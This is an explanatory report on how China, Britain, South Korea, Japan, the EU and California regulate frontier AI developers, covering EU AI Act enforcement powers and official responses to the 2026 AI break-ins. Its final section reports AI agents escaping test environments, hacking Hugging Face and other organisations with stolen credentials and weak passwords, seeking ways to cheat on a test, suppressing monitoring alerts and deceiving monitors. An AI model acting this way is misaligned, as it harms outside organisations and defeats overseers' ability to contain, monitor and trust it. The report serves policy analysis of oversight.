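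More is known about what happens to companies that skip the process. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that the Cyberspace Administration may take down public services that have not filed, especially if they have many users or produce illegal content. It also reports that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion service, is being criminally prosecuted for pornography that the AI generated. Companion services that imitate people must undergo a security assessment when they reach certain thresholds, such as a million registered users, and app stores must verify compliance before listing a service.

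A developer in China therefore has good reason to take the filing rules seriously. Taking down a service ends its income. Unlike California's fines, a prosecution also threatens the founder personally. But the Alien Chat case was about pornography, and the guide's other grounds for intervention are a missing filing, illegal content and the size of the audience. None of these gives a developer particular reason to fear punishment over what its model could do in a laboratory.

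### Britain's regulators and voluntary testing

The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the government believes in regulating the vast majority of systems at the point of use. In practice, existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data and Ofcom for online safety. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

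This works tolerably well when a bank uses a biased model to judge loan applications, because a regulator can act against the bank. It does little about a model that is dangerous before anyone uses it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* criticises British law for putting responsibility on those who use AI rather than those who design it, and says that regulators can neither test a system before release nor prevent the release. The Information Commissioner's Office was less worried about its own field, and told the committee that the challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

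Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give it early access under voluntary agreements, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Narayan claimed that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. The institute has no statutory power, so it can't demand access to a model or delay its release.

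The arrangement also depends on the US government. The Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the British institute had resumed its tests by 12 October, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A company could be willing to share its model with the institute but unable to do so. A British law on access would not fully solve this for American companies, since it might require them to hand over what their own government told them to withhold.

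### The missing British bill

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 used its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, to promise "appropriate legislation to place requirements" on developers of the most powerful models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, an opinion piece from spring 2026, complains that there was still no bill or consultation some 20 months later.

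The government originally planned a narrow bill that would have made companies submit their models to the institute for testing. According to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian news report, ministers postponed it to align with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. They then talked of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. The report also cites a survey in which 88 per cent of respondents wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses serious risks. In January 2026 the then technology secretary, Liz Kendall, still presented light regulation as one of Britain's attractions, saying "we don't stymie business with unnecessary red tape" (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*).

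The government updated Parliament on 7 September, after AI agents broke into outside organisations that summer. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) announced £115 million for AI biosecurity and a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He also pointed to new security advice and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but did not list a frontier AI bill. He argued that existing best practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. That may be right, but frontier developers do not have to follow the advice, so his argument could equally support making it compulsory.

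A week later, on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single independent regulator. The bill would set heavier duties for riskier systems, require prior approval for some of them and ban some uses. It would also limit the development of very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence. The regulator would write codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules. In *AI & Human Rights*, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), lawyers at the firm Brabners, warn that one regulator for every sector might not understand how AI works in both a hospital and a law firm. That objection is weaker for frontier models, because testing them takes much the same expertise whoever later uses them.

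Ministers have since sounded more willing to legislate. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government is considering changes to the cyber bill so that organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" and that incident reporting might apply only to the victims.

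Her last point follows from the purpose of the cyber bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and managed IT providers. If an AI agent seriously attacked a hospital, the hospital would have to report it within 24 hours, but the company whose agent did it might have no duty to report anything. Some members of the House of Lords want to use the bill to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers, or to create a single cyber regulator, but the government has so far rejected a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

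On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Among other gaps, it found no powers to demand access to models or halt their deployment, no mandatory incident reporting, and no controls on internal deployment. It proposed new legislation, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Twelve days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and set up a cabinet committee on AI. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. His announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), mentions the cyber bill but no AI bill.

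Officials say they are cautious partly because Britain doesn't control most of the technology. LBC's *UK will ‘heed the warnings’ about AI risks* reports that Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds called this "a difficult situation" because frontier technology comes mainly from the United States and China. In September the government rejected a legal "kill switch", arguing that blocking a model inside Britain would do little if the model was still available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

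That is a fair point about OpenAI, for which Britain is a host country. It is weaker for Google DeepMind, which British officials could inspect directly if Parliament gave them the power. They might still be unable to halt a training run on servers in another country, and Google could move the work to California if it disliked the law.

### Penalties in South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan have both passed general AI laws, but neither law carries heavy penalties for a large developer. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and its maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Companies can be fined for failing to tell users they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, or disobeying a government order to stop or correct a violation. The government promised a grace period of at least a year, so the first fines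 could not come before January 2027.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, imposes no penalties. Companies must try to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful uses of AI and offer guidance. A company that ignores the guidance may suffer bad publicity.

### Which gap each country has

China has AI rules and a regulator that has enforced them. The main gap is that the rules don't cover the conduct that matters most for catastrophic risk. The authorities could add tests for weapons and hacking abilities to a review that companies already go through. Internal deployment would need a new rule, because companies don't have to file models that they keep from the public.

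The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute may well notice that a model is dangerous, but no British body could then order the developer to withhold it, because no rule gives any of them that power. MPs have also heard that the sector regulators lack resources.

South Korea has a rule backed by a fine, but its regulator has chosen not to impose the fine during the grace period. Japan's government can investigate and advise a company, but it cannot punish one that ignores its advice.

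## How far can the EU constrain developers based elsewhere?

The European Union can set conditions for any developer that wants to offer a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand a developer's documents, test its models, take them off the EU market and fine the developer. The Commission has far less power over a model that the developer keeps out of the EU or never sells.

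### When the AI Act applies to a foreign company

The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, sets duties for providers of *general-purpose* models, which can perform many different tasks. A company takes on these duties when it places such a model on the EU market, for example through an app, a paid interface for programmers or a download. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the location of the company's head office makes no difference. OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepSeek in Hangzhou therefore have the same duties as Mistral in Paris. Most providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it whom officials can contact.

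Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. However, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, once a provider knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, it must notify the Commission, possibly months before release. If a company trains a model in California and uses it only there, for its own research, the Commission still has little basis to act.

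### Duties under Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to providers of all general-purpose models. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. The provider must

- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request;
- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and can't do;
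- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. They are not exempt from the training summary, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold now under review. By Epoch AI's estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking falls below that threshold but above the lower one for general-purpose models, so only Article 53 applies to it unless the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model.

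The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses at EU level. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples of these risks: hacking, harmful manipulation of people, models that escape human control, damage to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

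Article 55 of the EU AI Act is stricter on paper than California's SB 53. A developer with a vague framework could comply with SB 53 and still breach Article 55, because Article 55 requires developers to reduce the risk itself. However, the Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. If a company said its safeguards were good enough, the Commission would have to show they were not, and a court might have to decide.

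The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market from that day on, but providers of earlier models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so it has the extra two years for that model, but OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, too late to qualify. The delay matters less for the most capable models, which developers tend to replace within a year, than for older models with public weights, which people can keep using indefinitely.

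### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short and leave room for doubt about what counts as "adequate" protection or a "sufficiently detailed" summary. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is meant to clarify such requirements. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models.

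*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the Code. xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the signatories Soares names is Chinese.

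Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code, so Meta has the same legal duties as Google. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they are meeting those duties, and the European Commission has promised them less paperwork and more legal certainty in return. They also send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each systemic-risk model. A company that has not signed must explain how it intends to comply, and the Commission has a channel for such reports. If the Commission fines a company, it must take account of commitments made under the Code when it sets the amount.

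In practice the Code may bind companies that rejected it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as EU representative for model providers, writes that the AI Office now expects a provider to have signed the Code or be "complying with its three chapters another way" (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If he is right, Meta must still do most of what the Code requires, even though it didn't sign. Meta could challenge that expectation in court, since the Act lets companies choose other means of compliance.

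### The Commission's powers, from mildest to most severe

The Commission says it prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and engineers discuss a company's safety practices. It may use formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these as three powers designed to escalate in sequence, backed by fines.

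Article 91 lets the European Commission request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline.

EU law often distinguishes between a *simple request* and a *request by decision*. For AI systems (the finished products built on models) that the AI Office supervises directly, Mondaq explains that a company need not answer a simple request, but can be fined if its reply is incorrect or misleading. A request by decision is more formal, and an incomplete reply can also lead to a fine.

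The position is less clear for models. Article 91 doesn't mention the two kinds of request. Under it, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. But according to Mätzler, the AI Office titled its first letters to model providers "Simple request for information", so a company that ignored one might argue that replying was optional. The Act's wording favours the Commission, and Mondaq also treats the letters as binding.

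The AI Office can test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do it if the documents don't settle whether a company complies, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the office request access to the model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

The European Commission spelled out those means in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access can cover the model's weights and the computers that host it, and can match every level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission can specify how fast the model must respond, so a company can't hand over a version too slow to test properly. It can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the testers were doing. Such logs could reveal the test questions, and a developer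 that knew them could train the model to pass. The rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

These articles give officials no power to search a model provider's offices or interview its staff. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can do both when it investigates AI systems. For a model, it needs the company's cooperation, and if a company in California refuses, the Commission can only penalise it for refusing.

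Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider do what Articles 53 and 54 require, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined. Before requesting measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation showing a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for withdrawal, which is available "where necessary and appropriate", so the Commission doesn't always have to try milder measures first.

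The July rules allow the Commission to keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an infringement appears likely on first examination. A company might challenge this power, since the Act called on the Commission only to set detailed procedures and safeguards.

A recall works well on a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can cut off European customers. It works badly on published weights, because European users who had downloaded them would keep their copies even if a developer such as DeepSeek removed the file from its website.

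The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. A start-up with €50 million could in theory owe €15 million, or 30 per cent of its turnover, though the Act requires the Commission to be proportionate. The Commission can impose a fine only if the infringement was intentional or negligent.

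Fines take time because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings, let it see the evidence and give it at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years from the infringement to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts the clock, up to a normal maximum of ten years. Collecting from a company with European subsidiaries and customers should be feasible. Collecting from a Chinese developer that gives its weights away and owns nothing in Europe would be much harder, because Chinese courts, like American ones, have no general duty to collect EU fines.

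### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission first used these powers within a month, by sending information requests to AI companies. Mätzler dates the letters to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent them to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also quoted the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, that week. The later date may come from her LinkedIn post announcing the requests, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

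The Commission sent two sets of letters. One asked the developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft and tampering, whether outsiders evaluate the models, and how they monitor them after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on how to conduct an external evaluation. Virkkunen later confirmed that the recipients of its questions included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

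The other set went to companies that had not published a training-data summary and had stayed out of the AI Office's informal dialogues. Mondaq counts more than 30 of these companies, but that is probably the total for both sets, because Virkkunen, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, counted about ten companies questioned on safety and about twenty on copyright and training data. Even twenty is a lot, since the duty to publish a summary had applied to new models for a year and is one of the easiest in the Act to check. Anyone can see whether the document exists.

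### Do companies follow EU rules worldwide?

European rules sometimes change what companies do outside Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the *Brussels effect* in 2012. A company that wants European customers has to meet European standards, and it may find it cheaper to meet them everywhere than to follow different standards in different places. In her account, this happens when the EU has a large market, strict rules and the capacity to enforce them, when the people the rules protect can't easily move elsewhere, and when the company can't easily split its product or production by region. For example, a chemicals firm that moves its headquarters out of Europe must still follow EU rules to sell to its customers there.

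Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They distinguish a *de facto* effect, in which companies choose to follow EU rules elsewhere, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the rules. They expected parts of the AI Act to produce both, and thought the *de facto* effect particularly likely among large American technology companies with "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. That prediction cannot be tested yet, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

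The developer of a general-purpose model can follow an EU rule everywhere, make a separate European version, or stay out of Europe. Suppose it expects €500 million in profit from Europe, before the cost of the rule. If following the rule worldwide would cost €80 million, including any business lost in other countries, and a separate version would cost €120 million, the company will follow the rule worldwide. If the rule also delayed every release, and the delay cost €300 million outside Europe, worldwide compliance would cost €380 million and the company would make a separate version instead. It would stay out of Europe only if both options cost more than €500 million.

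The answer can therefore differ from one duty to the next, even for the same model. Developers train a frontier model once, at great expense, and then serve the same weights in many countries. If a company tests whether the model helps with biological weapons, the results apply to users everywhere, and securing the weights protects them against thieves anywhere. Copyright rules have a similar effect, because excluding a European publisher's books only for European users would require training a second model. Once a company publishes a training summary, people outside the EU can read it too.

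Other measures are easy to confine to Europe. A company can show a label or switch off a feature only for European users, or delay a European launch while it sells the model elsewhere. It can also filter its model's answers more strictly in Europe. If the Commission demanded better safeguards against hacking, the company might be able to satisfy it with such a filter and leave the American version unchanged.

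Some companies have held products back from the EU. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only that July, after questions from the Irish data-protection regulator. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple delayed several AI features in the EU over competition rules. These cases show that large companies will forgo European sales for a time, but they are weak evidence about the AI Act's safety duties because they mostly concerned privacy or competition law.

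Clear cases of the Act changing a developer's safety practice worldwide are harder to find. Several American developers signed the safety chapter and publish safety frameworks that apply to their models everywhere, but some had such frameworks before the Code existed, and California now requires them too. The Code and SB 53 may be similar because the EU influenced California, or because both borrowed from what leading companies already did. Many companies ignored the rule on training data inside Europe, so it can hardly have changed what they did elsewhere.

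### Trade pressure from the United States

Bradford's conditions assume the EU will use its powers. Most of the companies with the strongest models are American, and the US government has objected to European digital rules in general. Soares reports that when the Commission announced in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The threat matters because the Commission also negotiates trade for all the member states. A fine on an American AI company could bring tariffs on unrelated European goods, such as cars.

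A group of researchers and civil-society organisations still urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. By her count, the AI Office had only about 35 people working on enforcement, and she wanted it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

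So far the pressure has not stopped enforcement. A month after Trump's threat, the Commission sent its AI Act requests to companies including American ones. In September Google changed its search results to stop favouring its own services, according to etailment. We can't infer much from either step about how the Commission would handle a serious AI case. Answering a questionnaire is a small burden for a company, while an order to withdraw a leading American model would anger Washington and deprive European firms of a model they rely on. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the EU needs its own foundation models to avoid depending on American and Chinese ones.

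Article 93 lets the Commission settle with a company under investigation. The company can promise specific safety measures, and the Commission can make the promise legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If the company breaks the promise, the Commission can reopen the case. A settlement would avoid a public fight over a fine or a ban, and it might change a model's safeguards sooner than years of litigation would. But the Commission could also accept weak promises for the sake of a trade deal, and outsiders could judge whether it had done so only if it published the terms.

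## What did regulators do about the AI break-ins of 2026?

By early December 2026, California had sued OpenAI over the break-ins, and the European Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. No court had yet ruled, and the Commission had imposed no penalty. California based its lawsuit on general laws about public nuisance and unfair business practices. In the state's view, its AI law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

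### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, according to City & State PA (2026). The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks without waiting for instructions. They had fewer safety restrictions than usual because OpenAI expected the environment to contain them, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

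The agents got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face's servers. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information to help them cheat on the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be finding out how the test was scored.

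About 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and announced the intrusion. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

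Other developers soon reported similar problems. On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) traces this to a faulty set-up at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, which gave Claude real internet access instead of a simulation. Claude used fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. Meta disclosed comparable incidents within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in October the EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen also named Google DeepMind and independent testing organisations among those that had lost control of agents.

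OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, so we can't infer from this figure how many outside organisations were breached.

One of the incidents in California's complaint predates the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that in June, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites. In such a case, officials in a host country like Australia depend on noticing the intrusion themselves or on the company telling them.

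### Did SB 53 require a report?

California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting a critical safety incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The statute's text, which AGORA reproduces, mostly supports that view, but one part of the definition of such an incident leaves some doubt.

Three of the law's four types of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and accounts of the attack describe none of these.

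The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which must be reported even if nobody is hurt. Press summaries often omit this. For example, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the reporting duty as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise.

Whether the Hugging Face attack fits this type depends on three conditions:

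- **The model must have used deception against its developer.** Breaking through a barrier is not necessarily deceptive. But the state's later complaint alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior".
- **The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it.** OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so this condition is probably met.
- **The conduct must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.** The law's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI could reply that agents trying to do well on a test were nowhere near causing a billion dollars of damage.

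The state would also have needed to know whether the two models exceeded SB 53's compute threshold. Epoch AI estimated that the earlier GPT-5 did not.

So the state's conclusion is defensible, but the opposite one would have been too. A different OpenAI incident seems to fit the reporting requirement better. According to the Attorney General's complaint, the company reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this deceptively and it raised catastrophic risk, OpenAI had a duty to report it to the state. The public can't check whether OpenAI did so, because incident reports are exempt from public-records requests and the state's yearly summaries will be anonymised.

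In November 2025, before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* warned that California had no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That prediction has been largely accurate so far. The public learned of the attack from the victim and then from OpenAI, and the figure of 80 incidents became public through the Attorney General's inquiry.

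### OpenAI's proposal to strengthen the law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that it was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

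OpenAI defines a serious incident as conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". The attack on Hugging Face would count, and so might a failed attempt, since the definition requires only that the conduct *could* have this effect. But an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing confidential data might not count. An agent that disabled OpenAI's monitoring without touching another company's systems would not count either.

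SB 53 already applies to a developer once it starts training a frontier model, and its definition of a critical safety incident is not limited to released models. The proposal is therefore only partly right to suggest that the law fell short because the models were still being tested. The attack fell outside the reporting duty mainly because nobody was hurt. A duty to monitor models during testing would still add to the law, which now mostly leaves monitoring to each company's own safety framework.

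Governor Gavin Newsom went further on 18 September, ordering state agencies to recommend changes that would make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He also asked how the state could require outside safety evaluators, independent verification of safety frameworks and a way to shut down a model in an emergency. The agencies had until 16 November to report, and CalMatters noted that their advice could be the basis for a special legislative session.

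Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws, doubted that legislation could keep up. On 4 September they asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with third parties verifying compliance. KTVU reports that they did not see the pact as a replacement for government action.

### California v. OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta could investigate OpenAI without SB 53. He had also helped approve the company's corporate restructuring in 2025. As part of that approval, OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter relaying a Politico report.

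Bonta had opened a formal investigation by 6 September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, around 1 October, according to an announcement by the California Department of Justice. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates the subpoena to September, but IBTimes UK also gives October.

On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit has two claims, neither brought directly under SB 53.

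One of California's claims against OpenAI uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta says the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped while assuring the public that it constantly supervised them.

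The other claim is public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that unsafe testing puts businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk, and that this risk outweighs the social value of the tests. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

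The state wants the court to

- order OpenAI to change its practices, including by installing monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026);
- make OpenAI return money or property it gained through unfair competition;
- make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct;
- impose civil penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation.

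The penalties could be tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, would together owe 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so 80 violations of that law could have cost up to $80 million. The total would be much higher if the court counted each person misled by OpenAI's statements as a separate violation. Even so, the order to change its practices is likely to matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

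OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework to detect agents that depart from its instructions. He said OpenAI would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

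Bonta disputes that last point. His office says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. He also accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

Arguing that every laboratory has the same problem may not help OpenAI much in court. If the whole industry knew that agents could escape from tests, OpenAI can less easily claim that it could not have foreseen one escaping. The argument is stronger as a complaint about fairness, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins but Bonta's suit names only OpenAI.

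Public nuisance looks harder to prove than unfair competition. The July attack directly hit one company, and much of the danger Bonta describes, such as attacks on power grids and hospitals, has not happened. The unfair competition claim depends less on future danger. If OpenAI told the public that it supervised its tests closely and its own records show otherwise, the state has concrete evidence for that claim.

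### Other American authorities

In August a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) says OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. But OpenAI was still testing the model, and many of the duties in state AI laws begin only on release. In September Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to Congress asking it to regulate large AI developers.

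The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, much as Bonta can under California law. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. The FTC may since have widened the inquiry to cover the break-ins.

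Criminal law is hard to apply to these events. The main federal computer-intrusion statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, but OpenAI says no human directed the agents' actions, and prosecutors can't charge a model with a crime. Bonta's civil claims avoid this problem because they concern how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public, so he doesn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack.

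### The EU's questions and the exemption for testing

The European Commission began by holding informal talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, in The Financial Express, reported the talks on 31 July, and reported that both companies had already briefed the Commission. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act against either company until 2 August.

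In August, the European Commission sent leading developers its first formal requests, which covered security in general, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic also handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission's AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests in October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November.

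Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

The AI Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, so some lawyers conclude that it does not cover the break-ins at all. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

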